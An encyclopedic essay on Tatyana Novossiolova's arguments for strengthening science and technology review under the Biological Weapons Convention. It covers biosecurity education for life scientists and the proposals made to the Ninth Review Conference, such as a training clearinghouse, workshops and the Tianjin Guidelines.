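# Tatyana Novossiolova on science and technology review under the Biological Weapons Convention

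## How the Biological Weapons Convention keeps up with science

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975, and now has 189 member states, called States Parties. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of such weapons in war. The BWC also forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them, which made it the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has only fifteen articles, though *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), notes that later conferences have supplemented it with agreed understandings of what the articles mean.

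Biology has changed a great deal since 1972, and the States Parties need a way to learn about new advances and judge what they mean for the treaty. This process is called science and technology review. Tatyana Novossiolova, an arms control analyst at the Center for the Study of Democracy in Sofia, has argued, mostly with co-authors, that the BWC needs a stronger review process and that educating scientists should be part of it. The treaty has little permanent institutional structure, which helps explain the argument.

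### What the ban covers

Article I, the central prohibition, bars states from holding biological agents or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if the types and quantities have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but putting the same bacteria in a warhead is a violation, and so is holding far more than any peaceful work could require.

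Without the words about origin, a state could have argued that the treaty covered only what occurs in nature, and not a product made in a factory. Toxins are poisons that living things make, but chemists can also synthesise them, as a United Nations legal introduction to the treaty points out. Biologists can now alter microbes or build them. A definition built on intent keeps the ban comprehensive even for techniques that nobody could have anticipated around 1970, as Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) note in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

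Science needs review even though the ban already covers new discoveries, mostly because everything except the ban's scope can change. A new technique might make biological weapons seem more useful to a government than before, or offer a way around export controls. It might also help the treaty's purposes, for instance by making outbreaks easier to detect. Revill and colleagues give these examples and also indicate the scale of the task. By their count, yearly publications on biotechnology rose from 492 in 1990 to 3,519 in 2018, and the number of countries producing them rose from 31 to 113.

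The drafters foresaw the problem, though not its size. Article XII provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working and requires them to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to it.

### The meetings and the people behind them

These Review Conferences take place in Geneva about every five years. States Parties have held nine since 1980, and UNODA's introductory brochure, *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), dates the tenth to 2027. The conferences make the big decisions, but they are brief. The Ninth ran from 28 November to 16 December 2022, according to its Final Document, which appears in CBW Magazine's *Ninth Review Conference of the States Parties* (2022).

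Between Review Conferences, the States Parties hold an annual Meeting of States Parties. From 2018 to 2020 they prepared for it with five Meetings of Experts, each on a set topic; the second, MX2, dealt with science and technology. The Ninth Review Conference then created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the group is open to all States Parties. It has been negotiating, among other things, a standing mechanism for science review.

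Decisions require consensus, so a single State Party can block any decision. In 2018 the States Parties could not agree on what that summer's Meetings of Experts had concluded. *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention at the 9th Review Conference*, a paper on biological security education, therefore relies on the five chairs' summaries for its account of what the experts discussed.

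The expert meetings also had weaknesses. Revill and colleagues cite a list from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. States set five years of topics in advance, which is poorly suited to a fast-moving science. Non-specialists did too much of the talking. Invited scientists described advances without discussing their implications for the treaty, and specific questions from States Parties went unanswered.

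Between sessions, this work depends on the small Implementation Support Unit, which helps to convene the meetings, publishes the documents and keeps an up-to-date record of what past conferences have agreed. In 2017 it had a staff of three and was at risk of closing because members had not paid their dues. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017), a collection of blog posts, reports that the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote an urgent letter asking members to pay, after which the three staff had their contracts extended to the end of the year. A unit that size can hardly assess a field like synthetic biology, though it can organise a discussion of it.

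The BWC also has no body to verify that states comply. Since 1986 the States Parties have agreed to exchange information on matters such as laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants, but nobody has a standing mandate to inspect. In a chapter of Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), Novossiolova describes two consequences. A secret programme can go unnoticed for a long time, as the Soviet one did despite employing tens of thousands of scientists at its peak. And a complaint about a breach goes to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

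### The chemical weapons comparison

The Biological Weapons Convention is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The chemical convention has a permanent organisation that verifies compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and a Scientific Advisory Board. According to Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the treaty itself requires member states to have the OPCW's Director-General set up the board.

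The board's independent experts advise the Director-General, who can pass the advice on to the member states. They can also form temporary working groups with outside specialists. One such group, which began in 2011 and delivered its final report in 2014, examined the convergence of biology and chemistry, a subject that concerns both treaties. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2019) write in *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* that its members were scientists from industry, universities and defence laboratories, along with toxicologists, analytical chemists and chemical engineers. The full board also gives delegates an expert assessment of scientific developments before each of the chemical treaty's own review conferences, the latest of which, when that paper was written, was in 2018.

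BWC delegates have no standing board to review science and technology for them. Brackmann and three colleagues wrote in 2022 that the treaty lacked an effective review process, and that the work therefore fell entirely to the States Parties that chose to do it. Three of the four work at Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute, and Switzerland has submitted papers on a review mechanism, so they are hardly neutral. But the UNIDIR study found similar shortcomings.

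Copying the chemical board would not be simple, though. That board works partly because it has a director-general to advise. The BWC has no director-general and no organisation, so a board of scientists would report to 189 governments at once. According to Revill and colleagues, the States Parties have to settle early whom a review is for and what they mean to do with its advice.

### One advance, and the questions it raises

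A review might, for example, consider the synthesis of a virus from its published genetic sequence. In 2020, researchers in Switzerland did this with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Brackmann and colleagues report that the researchers had a reconstructed virus 33 days after the sequence data appeared in a public database.

Article I clearly covers synthetic viruses in the same way as natural ones. The treaty allows a laboratory to make a synthetic virus to study a pandemic, but prohibits making the same virus as a weapon.

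Risk and benefit are harder to assess. The benefit in this case was large, since published sequences also let companies start on vaccines almost at once. The risk is that somebody uses the same method to start an outbreak. Brackmann and colleagues add that this becomes a practical worry only when building a virus is easier than obtaining a natural sample, or when the person wants an altered version. Whether that condition holds is a factual question, and the answer can change from one Review Conference to the next. A risk can also turn out to be less alarming than people expected. Participants at the Swiss conference series that Brackmann and colleagues describe feared early on that 3D printing would let weapons makers evade export controls, but by 2022 the technology had not developed that way.

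Work of this kind is dual-use research, meaning research done for peaceful ends whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, adopt the World Health Organization's longer definition, which counts harm to crops, animals and the environment as well as to people. They admit that it is broad. Much ordinary virology could conceivably be misused, so whether a project counts depends mostly on how direct the misuse would be and how serious the harm, and judging that takes people who know the science.

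States might decide that existing law is enough, or they might tighten the national measures that Article IV requires of them or ask universities to screen projects. According to the 2021 article, the World Health Organization's laboratory manual calls for institutional biosafety committees to look for misuse risks when scientists propose a project, while they carry it out and before they publish. Restricting access to sequences would have much greater drawbacks, given how much open data helped in developing the vaccines. A scientific board could lay out these options and say which rest on good evidence, but delegates would still have to choose among them.

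### Novossiolova and the place of outside experts

Novossiolova earned a BA in international relations and security studies and a PhD in international politics and security at the University of Bradford, according to the biography published by the biosafety federation IFBA. Much of Novossiolova's early work concerned biological security education, which teaches life scientists about the BWC, the risk of misuse and their own duties. Novossiolova co-edited a guide for that purpose, *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), with Simon Whitby, Walther and Dando, also of Bradford. There is also an interactive training manual, available in several languages according to SIPRI's *Dr Tatyana Novossiolova*. At the Center for the Study of Democracy, Novossiolova was first a research fellow in the Law Program and is now a senior analyst working on arms control, non-proliferation and geoeconomics.

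An analyst at a research institute attends BWC meetings as a member of civil society, which limits how they can take part. They can make a statement in the time States Parties set aside for civil society, brief delegations, and speak at side events, which are talks and panels held alongside the official programme. UNODA's listing for December 2024 includes a side event on Uganda's biosecurity strategy from 13:15 to 14:45. The UN streams the public sessions, so they are easy to watch.

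Civil society experts cannot take part in decisions or submit working papers, the documents through which proposals formally enter a meeting. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference 2022* lists working papers with the governments that submitted them, such as Kazakhstan, Cuba and the United Kingdom. An outside expert with a proposal has to find a state willing to put it forward. One of the InterAcademy Partnership's complaints is that it is difficult to get anything from side events and informal sessions into the formal work.

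### The web of prevention

Novossiolova's more specific proposals rest on an idea set out in the 2019 briefing paper and the 2021 article, both written with Whitby, Malcolm Dando and Graham Pearson. Pearson had introduced the idea in 1993 as a "web of deterrence", reasoning that no arms control treaty is certain to work by itself and that states should surround each one with other measures. The later version, called the "web of prevention", also covers accidents and natural disease.

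The four authors sort the strands by purpose. Biosafety measures, which guard against accidental release and natural outbreaks, are the rules for handling and shipping pathogens, controls on modified organisms, and the systems that protect human, animal and plant health. Biosecurity measures, which guard against deliberate misuse, are the prohibition itself, export controls, counter-terrorism, and the physical security of laboratories together with oversight of dual-use research.

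The argument for overlapping measures is that each one leaves gaps. The BWC does not explicitly mention terrorists, so Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep them from getting biological weapons. Export controls can stop a shipment of equipment, but they do little about knowledge that anyone can read online. Locking up pathogen samples does not stop someone who can build a virus from its sequence, so research also needs oversight. Investigators often struggle to tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, so the same surveillance has to cover all three.

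This is a convincing account of who does what. It is less useful for setting priorities, because the authors do not estimate how much protection each strand adds or which gap matters most, which a government with a small budget would want to know. They do identify two tasks that the biological and chemical treaties share, reviewing science and reaching scientists through education and outreach. The OPCW has an advisory board for each, the second dating from December 2015, but the BWC has no equivalent of either.

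## The argument that educating scientists is part of the review

Novossiolova and several co-authors argue that the BWC needs scientists to be educated to strengthen its science and technology review, though the teaching may look like work for universities and the review like work for governments. They made this case three times in ten months. *After the Pandemic*, slides by Novossiolova, Malygina and colleagues for a talk in Sochi in June 2021, gave education a role in the review. Novossiolova, Shang and Dando (2021) then set out the idea in *Biological Security Education, Awareness, and Outreach as Essential Elements*, an article for CBW Magazine. On 6 April 2022, they gave a talk of the same title (Novossiolova, Shang and Dando, 2022) at "Biosecurity for All: The Role of Scientists", an online side event at the committee preparing the Ninth Review Conference.

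### The steps of the argument

Biology moves quickly, and in the magazine article Novossiolova and colleagues say that genome editing and gain-of-function experiments, which give a microbe new abilities, raise security concerns. Working scientists see such advances first. *Strengthening Biological Security after COVID-19*, a longer 2022 article by Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, describes these scientists as "on the frontlines of driving innovation". But few of them know the BWC or think about what other people might do with their results. The magazine article's explanation is that the danger in dual-use research often comes from a third party, so a researcher who means no harm may not notice it.

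The conclusion is that a review which relies on scientists needs scientists who know what to look for, but the reader has to supply most of the reasoning. The magazine article has the review in its title, but most of the text is about how laboratories, funders and publishers should manage risky research. Only in the last paragraph do the authors return to the review. They argue that it would improve if States Parties endorsed the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, partly because more scientists would engage with the treaty. They do not describe how a trained scientist's observation in the laboratory would reach the review in Geneva.

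One problem is that the argument expects scientists both to stop anyone misusing their research and to help governments understand what a new technique means for the treaty. Nearly all of the material on education concerns misuse, but a review mostly needs scientists' advice to governments.

Educating scientists could plausibly help the review, though. A virologist who has learned what Article I permits, and how past weapons programmes drew on ordinary research, would probably be better at explaining what an advance means for the treaty. The InterAcademy Partnership had found such explanations lacking at BWC meetings. Governments looking for advisers would also have more people to choose from.

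The States Parties have treated education as part of science review. In *Strengthening the Web of Prevention against Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a set of teaching notes, Novossiolova (2022) recalls the mandate that the States Parties agreed in 2017 for the science meeting, MX2. It covered the benefits and risks of new technology, the assessment and management of biological risk, and a voluntary code of conduct together with biosecurity education. The link between education and review therefore already existed, though it was left underexplained.

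### What scientists know about misuse

The Sochi slides' evidence that scientists know little is a paper that Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, wrote for the US National Academies in 2017. Stearns believed that "very few of the more than 50 faculty" in Stanford's biology department knew of efforts to manage dual-use research, or of the board that advises the US government on it, beyond what they had read in news stories in science journals. The department's work ranges from structural biology to global ecosystems, so the lack of awareness he described extends across many specialisms.

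Still, it is one person's impression from talking to colleagues. It also concerns American policy, and a biologist could have heard of the BWC but not of a US advisory board. A 2014 article on synthetic biology, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, provides broader and better evidence. It cites studies in countries including the United Kingdom, Argentina, Israel, Kenya and Ukraine that found practising life scientists had little awareness of either the treaty or the misuse risks of their own work. Those studies are more than a decade old, but they cover enough places to make the claim credible for their time.

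It is less clear whether scientists would worry more if they knew more. In a Swiss project from 2018, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most of the participating life scientists rated the risk of someone misusing biological material as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They reasoned that the tools had been around for years and that they knew of only one large incident of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour, but participants pointed out that their strict biosafety rules covered many of the same issues. A course on the BWC will inform scientists who have never heard of it, but may have less effect on those who have considered the risk and think it is small. However, the small number of past incidents is weak evidence about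 techniques that are only now becoming easy.

### Team-based learning and the cartoons

Novossiolova had been working on how to teach this material for some years before the Sochi talk. At a side event during the August 2015 Meeting of Experts, Novossiolova (2015, *Enhancing Biosecurity Education*) presented the Bradford textbook that became *Preventing Biological Threats* and argued that the teaching method matters as much as the content. The method was team-based learning, in which students read the material beforehand and take a short test, first alone and then as a team. They go through the answers with the teacher and then work together on two exercises that apply the material. *Biological Security Education Handbook* (Novossiolova, 2016) is an 85-page manual for this approach.

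Novossiolova told the 2015 audience that the method was easy to replicate and needed no extensive prior training. But in the later Sochi slides, Novossiolova and colleagues say that biosecurity courses are hard to construct because they mix science, social science and ethics, and that successful programmes have proved difficult to replicate. Both statements can be true if a classroom technique is easier to replicate than a whole programme, but the later one is more relevant to a worldwide treaty.

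There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Novossiolova, Whitman and Dando (2019), in *Altering an appreciative system*, ask what kind of education could change scientists' professional habits, but their paper is theoretical. They borrow the idea of an "appreciative system" from the British writer Geoffrey Vickers, meaning roughly a profession's shared sense of what is worth noticing and what counts as good conduct. They conclude that effective teaching has to be interdisciplinary and active, and that education is essential to changing such a system but not enough on its own.

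Some figures in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) come closer to measuring results. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 people in the United States worked with the pathogens and toxins that the federal government controls most tightly. They reported no thefts, one lost shipment out of 3,412, and eleven laboratory infections, none of them fatal. The report attributes this record to rigorous training, but the special legal controls on these laboratories may also explain part of it. Handling anthrax safely is also a different skill from recognizing how someone else could misuse a new technique. On that second skill, Stearns told the National Academies that there was "very little data" about what scientists understand, and called for a better understanding of whether existing teaching works.

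Novossiolova, Dando and Lijun Shang of London Metropolitan University wrote the cartoon series to reach scientists who would never sign up for a course, and the university published it in 2021. According to the Sochi slides, they wanted something scientists would find interesting and could keep using for a long time without further help. Scientists already communicate with graphs, flow charts and graphical abstracts, so cartoons with a little humour seemed a natural format.

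There are five two-page cartoons, with some recurring characters. In the first, set in 2017, a scientist gives a conference talk on gene editing, and a colleague raises the subject of misuse over coffee. Four years later the same scientist is on a video call about managing dual-use risks. In the second, three academics argue about a code of conduct on their way to see the dean, and two of them doubt it would be useful. The third follows a committee designing a course. In the fourth, a university debates how to screen research for misuse, and three years later there is a conversation in one of its genetics laboratories. The last is about "one health", the idea that human, animal and plant health depend on each other. Novossiolova's teaching notes go through the cartoons scene by scene and suggest topics for discussion, such as the arguments for and against a code.

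Volunteers and specialists in several countries translated the series from English into 12 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Urdu, and anyone can download it free. Novossiolova demonstrated it in June 2021 at a webinar held by the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine.

A teacher also tried the cartoons in an elective seminar at the National University of Lanús in Argentina. Novossiolova and colleagues report that the students found them an easy way to teach complex security concepts, which is encouraging about their clarity. However, the seminar was on chemical and biological disarmament, in an international relations degree, so the students had chosen the subject and were not the life scientists for whom the series was made. Novossiolova and colleagues don't give the number of students or report any test before or after. They thank María Espona, one of the series' translators,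 for the information. We can't tell from this pilot whether a biologist who reads the cartoons remembers them a year later or treats an experiment differently.

### The nuclear and chemical models

Novossiolova and co-authors point to the nuclear and chemical fields as models for a more permanent arrangement. Novossiolova and Graham Pearson had proposed the nuclear model in 2011, and the 2015 presentation was based on it. The 2022 article adds the chemical one.

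The International Nuclear Security Education Network, set up in 2010, links universities and research institutes with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Any institution that teaches nuclear security, or plans to, can join. Kathyrn Millett, Dando and Shang, writing in CBW Magazine (2024), put the membership at 198, from 66 countries and international organisations. One working group deals with teaching materials, a second with teacher training and cooperation among universities, and a third with promoting the subject. The members meet every year to plan further work, and they have produced peer-reviewed textbooks, exchange programmes and degrees.

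Much of this depends on the IAEA, which convenes the meetings, runs the online hub and supports the network from its regular budget. The budget line for the network, which also covers other training and materials, was about €454,500 in 2023. That is a small sum for an international organisation, but the BWC has only a small support unit and no agency that could pay it or host the network.

The chemical treaty's Advisory Board on Education and Outreach has 15 independent experts, who advise the OPCW on how to reach students, teachers, industry and the public. The OPCW pays for flights, hotels and daily expenses for two meetings a year, but provides little for anything else. In a 2021 report the board complained that it had no secure funding for its activities, which left members with "a sense of inability to perform serious long-term tasks". Some had paid costs themselves. Millett, Dando and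 Shang find this "somewhat shocking" in an organisation with a budget of about €76 million in 2023.

They also criticise the board for mostly answering requests, whereas the nuclear network sets its own priorities every year. The chemical case is more instructive for anyone designing a biological version, because it shows that an education body set up under a treaty can have a mandate and good people and still be unable to do much teaching.

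### From awareness to assessment

Even if most life scientists understood the BWC, states would still need someone to choose the questions, collect the evidence, weigh benefits against risks and write an assessment that delegates can use. Stearns thought that relatively few practising scientists had the background to assess dual-use research. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter, two specialists from Sandia National Laboratories, told the National Academies that researchers tend to underrate the risk of their work because they are naturally enthusiastic about its benefits and usually lack specific information about what adversaries are doing. Education can correct some of that enthusiasm, but it cannot give a university biologist access to intelligence.

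Novossiolova and co-authors do not claim that education would be enough. Besides the caveat in the 2019 theoretical paper, they list methods for science and technology assessment, including cost-benefit analysis, as a separate task in the 2022 article, and say that it should go together with education. This answers the charge of naivety. It also makes their claim more modest, because education is then a way to improve the supply of experts for a review that states must organise by other means.

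The other worry is that voluntary teaching disappears when a grant ends or an enthusiastic lecturer retires. Novossiolova anticipated this in 2015 and asked for leadership by states, adequate money, clear milestones and indicators of effectiveness. In the longer term, she proposed sharing models for mandatory modules. Without a commitment on that scale, she warned, "ignorance would remain the norm". The cartoons are a cheaper answer, since they are free to download and need no upkeep, but nobody is required to read them.

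### What the States Parties have said and done

States have agreed that education matters since at least 1986, when the Second Review Conference noted the importance of including the ban in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military courses. Later conferences repeated the point, arguably in softer language. In 2011 and 2016 they noted the value of national measures to "encourage the consideration of development of appropriate arrangements" for raising awareness. This wording is so weak that it seems hard for a government not to comply.

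Individual governments were often more direct. In 2005 Russia proposed that scientists should be well informed about the ban and help to inform others. Australia warned the same year that codes of conduct would change little unless scientists were taught that the codes existed. In 2008 China, Japan and Pakistan all submitted papers that treated codes and education as reinforcing each other. In 2013 the Meeting of States Parties agreed on the value of education about the treaty, including active learning and assessment of the teaching's impact. Evidence from Lanús and elsewhere suggests that this assessment has lagged.

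The most substantial account of teaching in practice is Ukraine, Japan and the United Kingdom's *Awareness-raising, education and outreach* (2017), a working paper for that year's Meeting of States Parties. It describes a project in Ukraine that began in 2014 with British funding. By the end, 43 universities and more than 800 people had taken part. The organisers translated the Bradford textbook and Novossiolova's handbook into Ukrainian, and three universities tried out a new module with team-based learning. Teachers and students said it improved understanding and let them apply their knowledge in practice. Twenty-five universities formally confirmed that they were adopting the module in whole or in part.

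That is a much better result than a single seminar, although the working paper reports adoption and opinions, not measured changes in what students knew or did. The project also shows how the voluntary approach can run into difficulties. The team had planned to persuade the ministries that controlled curriculums, but a 2014 law gave that control to the universities, so the team had to persuade a large number of them instead. It succeeded, though Ukraine, Japan and the United Kingdom still named sustaining the results as a major challenge. Ten universities had signed agreements to continue working with the Palladin Institute of Biochemistry. The three governments recommended building networks, adapting teaching materials and planning for sustainability, and left each state to judge what suited it.

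Education was then on MX2's agenda, and support for it continued there. In 2018 France described a national charter for dual-use research, with education as a key element. At the 2019 meeting the United States said in a paper that "social awareness", combined with tools for assessing risk, could help to reduce misuse. Britain called in a paper for greater awareness and more contact among the different parts of the life sciences so that risk assessment would work better. This is close to what Novossiolova and co-authors needed, because it ties awareness to assessment. Neither government proposed a common curriculum, and Novossiolova noted in 2022 that no internationally approved one existed.

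At the preparatory committee in April 2022, Novossiolova, Dando, Shang and three other academics endorsed the *Statement on Biological Security Education to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), which London Metropolitan University's Biological Security Research Centre addressed to the delegates. The centre asked states to consider practical arrangements for exchanging experience of education between 2023 and 2025. This request was much smaller than the state-led system of 2015, and more realistic for a body that works by consensus.

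The centre later started its own international network, which Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues, in *The International Biological Security Education Network*, date to February 2024. In August 2025 the Biological Security Research Centre told the Working Group, in *From Concept to Action* (2025), that the chair's latest draft texts offered an opportunity for such a network. The passage it cited came under international cooperation and assistance, not science review. That December Shang (2025), in *Implementing biosecurity education*, presented the Working Group with plans for a pilot to run until the 2027 Review Conference.

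## The measures proposed to the Ninth Review Conference

In 2020 Novossiolova and Malcolm Dando's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention at the 9th Review Conference* built on the case for education by proposing three measures that States Parties could adopt at the conference: an online clearinghouse for training, a code of conduct for life scientists under the BWC, and a series of workshops. They expected the conference to meet in 2021, but the pandemic delayed it until the end of 2022.

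### How they arrived at the proposals

Novossiolova and Dando read working papers and reports from the Meetings of States Parties of 2017 to 2019, along with the chairs' summaries of the ten Meetings of Experts held in 2018 and 2019. They compiled the passages on education, training or outreach by meeting, and concluded that there was "a growing recognition among States Parties" of how much education could do for the treaty.

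The records do show support for the idea. At the 2019 science meeting, a number of States Parties stressed the "crucial importance" of awareness-raising and education in reducing the risks of dual-use research, and some wanted universities to teach the treaty's provisions. But the claim that recognition was growing is harder to support. The chairs wrote of "some", "several" or "many" States Parties, without names or numbers, and two years of summaries is a short period for judging a trend. A search for passages on education also can't show how much states cared about it compared with other topics. And Novossiolova and Dando counted a broad range of activities as education, including a Portuguese field exercise about a deliberate outbreak among livestock, which is training of a kind but has little to do with teaching biologists about misuse.

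The method is better suited to finding proposals that already had some backing. The chairs of the 2019 meetings had made this easier by compiling the year's proposals, including one for a model code of conduct and biosecurity education, in an aide-memoire. Richard Guthrie, who reports daily from BWC meetings, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) that one delegation blocked the aide-memoire's publication as an official document and gave no explanation.

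### The training clearinghouse

Governments would use the clearinghouse to find current training materials, sources of help with building capacity, and examples of good practice, including methods for field exercises and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario. It would also have information on what international organisations, government agencies, companies, funders and science publishers can each do for biosafety and biosecurity. Novossiolova and Dando suggested building it by adding interactive features to an existing online collection, the BWC's National Implementation Resource Repository. They did not say who would pay for it or keep the material up to date.

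They linked the clearinghouse to five articles of the treaty. The training and exercise materials would serve Article III (which forbids states to help anyone else acquire biological weapons), Article IV (national measures) and Article VII (assistance to a state endangered by a breach). The guide to who does what would serve Article I. Governments could also consult the site when drafting requests for help under Article X, which gives them a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

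The evidence of demand comes from the BWC's assistance and cooperation database, where states request and offer help. Biorisk management, which covers biosafety and biosecurity, made up 31.4% of all requests, and capacity building, training and education made up another 29.4%.

These were the two largest categories, so governments that used the database wanted this sort of help more than any other. Novossiolova and Dando don't give the total number of requests. The smallest total that would produce both percentages is 51, with 16 requests in one category and 15 in the other. The real total may have been higher, but if it was near 51, a few of the treaty's more than 180 members could have made most of the requests.

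We also can't tell from the shares what the governments needed. A request under biorisk management might be for laboratory equipment or an expert visit, which a website can't supply. The training category could cover any subject, so we can't tell whether anyone asked for teaching about the BWC itself. The best remedy also depends on why requests went unmet. A clearinghouse would be a cheap and sensible fix if suitable courses existed and governments could not find them, but money would do more good if donors were offering too few courses. The first possibility has a little support, since CBW Events reports that delegates in 2022 discussed how hard it was to match needs with offers.

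### The workshops

The workshops were meant for people in fields such as public health, agriculture and industry who would never attend a BWC meeting. Novossiolova and Dando wanted officials, companies, professional associations, researchers, students, funders and publishers to take part, in regional meetings and online. Participants would discuss what each group could do in practice to support Articles I, III and IV. The workshops could also support Articles VII and X by including exercises in preventing and responding to biological attacks.

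Of the three proposals, only this one has a stated source of money. States Parties would pay into a voluntary fund, which the Implementation Support Unit would administer. This was realistic because unpaid dues had nearly closed the unit in 2017 and a compulsory charge would have needed everyone's consent. However, a voluntary series lasts only as long as its donors stay interested. The unit, which had three permanent staff, would also have had to do the work. A seminar for publishers might be manageable, but an exercise like Portugal's, which involved experts from several international organisations, takes much more organising. Novossiolova and Dando did not estimate the cost of either.

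### From a model code to the Tianjin Guidelines

The code of conduct had the longest diplomatic history of the three. The Fifth Review Conference put codes for scientists on its work programme in 2002, and the Eighth encouraged their voluntary development in 2016. In 2018 China and Pakistan proposed a model code that the States Parties would develop under the BWC. Novossiolova and Dando favoured such a code because they thought it would make scientists aware of the treaty, encourage universities to set up courses, and reaffirm the States Parties' own commitment. They did not say which article it would serve, although Article IV is the obvious one, and did not discuss its cost.

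According to the chair's summary of the 2018 science meeting, many states wanted any code to be voluntary. They also wanted scientists to take an active part in writing it, so that it would be workable and scientists would see its relevance. In 2019 many delegations added that a code should be "aspirational in nature", and some stressed that governments could not impose one. At another meeting that year, the chair noted broad support for a voluntary code based on the proposal from "two States Parties", but some delegations pointed out that many national codes already existed.

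These conditions were hard to combine. The 2018 summary calls for scientists to participate, but "without pre-established timelines" and within a negotiation led by States Parties. A text that governments negotiate by consensus could take years and contain very little. Scientists could probably write a better one faster, but it would have no standing under the treaty.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, published in July 2021, partly solved this. The InterAcademy Partnership, which has more than 140 member academies, endorsed the Guidelines and issued them with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They set out ten elements for people writing or revising a code of conduct, one of which covers education and training. Scientific institutions had already done the drafting, so the States Parties had only to endorse the result.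 In August 2021 China and Pakistan submitted a working paper asking the Ninth Review Conference to do so, and to set up a way for states to exchange good practice in applying the Guidelines.

Novossiolova, Lijun Shang and Dando supported this request in their magazine article later that year, and called agreement on it a significant step towards better science review. Novossiolova and colleagues expected endorsement to increase contact between scientists and the treaty and to encourage biosecurity courses. They also thought a BWC mechanism tied to the Guidelines would give the States Parties a forum for exchange with other international efforts, such as the World Health Organization's work on foresight in science and technology.

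The link with the World Health Organization is the most direct of these benefits, because the WHO's foresight work already tries to identify important technologies early, as a BWC review would need to do. The other benefits are less direct, because neither a code nor a course gives scientists a way to contribute to the review. Endorsement would also have been non-binding, which made it easier for governments to accept but limited what it could achieve.

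### What the 2021 and 2022 reports asked for on science review

Novossiolova also co-authored two broader reports before the conference that covered chemical as well as biological weapons. In *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021) made recommendations to the United Kingdom and other States Parties, and they presented the report to the British Parliament that January. On science, they asked States Parties to ensure that the security implications of research "are effectively assessed and managed in an agreed review process". They wanted the process to be systematic and to consider benefits as well as risks, and they thought a code of conduct would strengthen it.

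In April 2022, Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues repeated the request almost word for word in *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, with the Tianjin Guidelines in place of the code.

Both reports mention a new body, but neither recommends one outright. Shang and colleagues list a "designated review body" among the proposals that states were already discussing. Edwards and colleagues include a "designated scientific advisory body" among possible measures, along with better methods for assessing risk. Neither team discusses the body's size, tasks or budget, who would choose its members, or whether they would sit as independent experts or government representatives. The closest thing to a funding proposal is a general recommendation that States Parties expand the mandate and resources of the Implementation Support Unit.

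The two teams also say surprisingly little about why the existing meetings fall short. They stress the pace of change in biology, and repeat a British warning about the combined effect of converging technologies, citizen science and easier access to information. These are good reasons to have a review, but they don't show that the yearly science meeting could not have carried one out. Edwards and colleagues come closer to explaining the shortcomings in their history of the treaty. They write that the meetings of 2012 to 2015 showed broad agreement on the BWC's importance but no meaningful consensus on practical steps, and that it was unclear whether the latest round would lead to any. But that complaint is about the whole programme of meetings, and a scientific body would not obviously solve the problem, since governments would still have to agree on what to do with its advice. The InterAcademy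 Partnership's criticisms of how the expert meetings used scientists would have made a stronger case.

Some governments were much more specific than the two reports about the design of the new body. UNODA's list of papers for the 2022 conference includes a Swiss working paper on a science and technology advisory process, a Russian one on a Scientific Advisory Committee, and draft terms of reference and rules of procedure from North Macedonia.

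Edwards and colleagues describe their recommendations as a synthesis of the contributors' perspectives and say that none should be taken as the view of any individual author, which is another reason for care in treating the reports as Novossiolova's own position. The 2020 paper is a better guide to what Novossiolova wanted from the conference, because it has only two authors and makes three definite proposals.

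### Novossiolova's part in the conference

CBW Events lists the organisations that spoke in the session for non-governmental organisations on 30 November 2022. They include the University of Bradford and Tianjin University, but not the Center for the Study of Democracy. The list does not name individual speakers or connect Novossiolova with any statement.

Novossiolova endorsed Ameneiros, Aziz, Barcroft and colleagues' *Joint NGO Statement* (2022), which opened the session. The speaker presented it on behalf of 17 organisations and 87 individual experts. Novossiolova is listed among the individuals, with the Center as an affiliation, but the Center is not one of the endorsing organisations. Dando helped to prepare the statement, and Shang also endorsed it.

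The signatories called on States Parties to endorse the Tianjin Guidelines and to provide adequate resources for biosecurity education. They also asked for a scientific review process, supported by a science officer in the Implementation Support Unit, that would monitor developments systematically and report to the States Parties. This proposal was more concrete than the recommendation in either of the two reports. But because there were so many signatories, Novossiolova's signature shows only a willingness to support the proposal, not that Novossiolova devised it.

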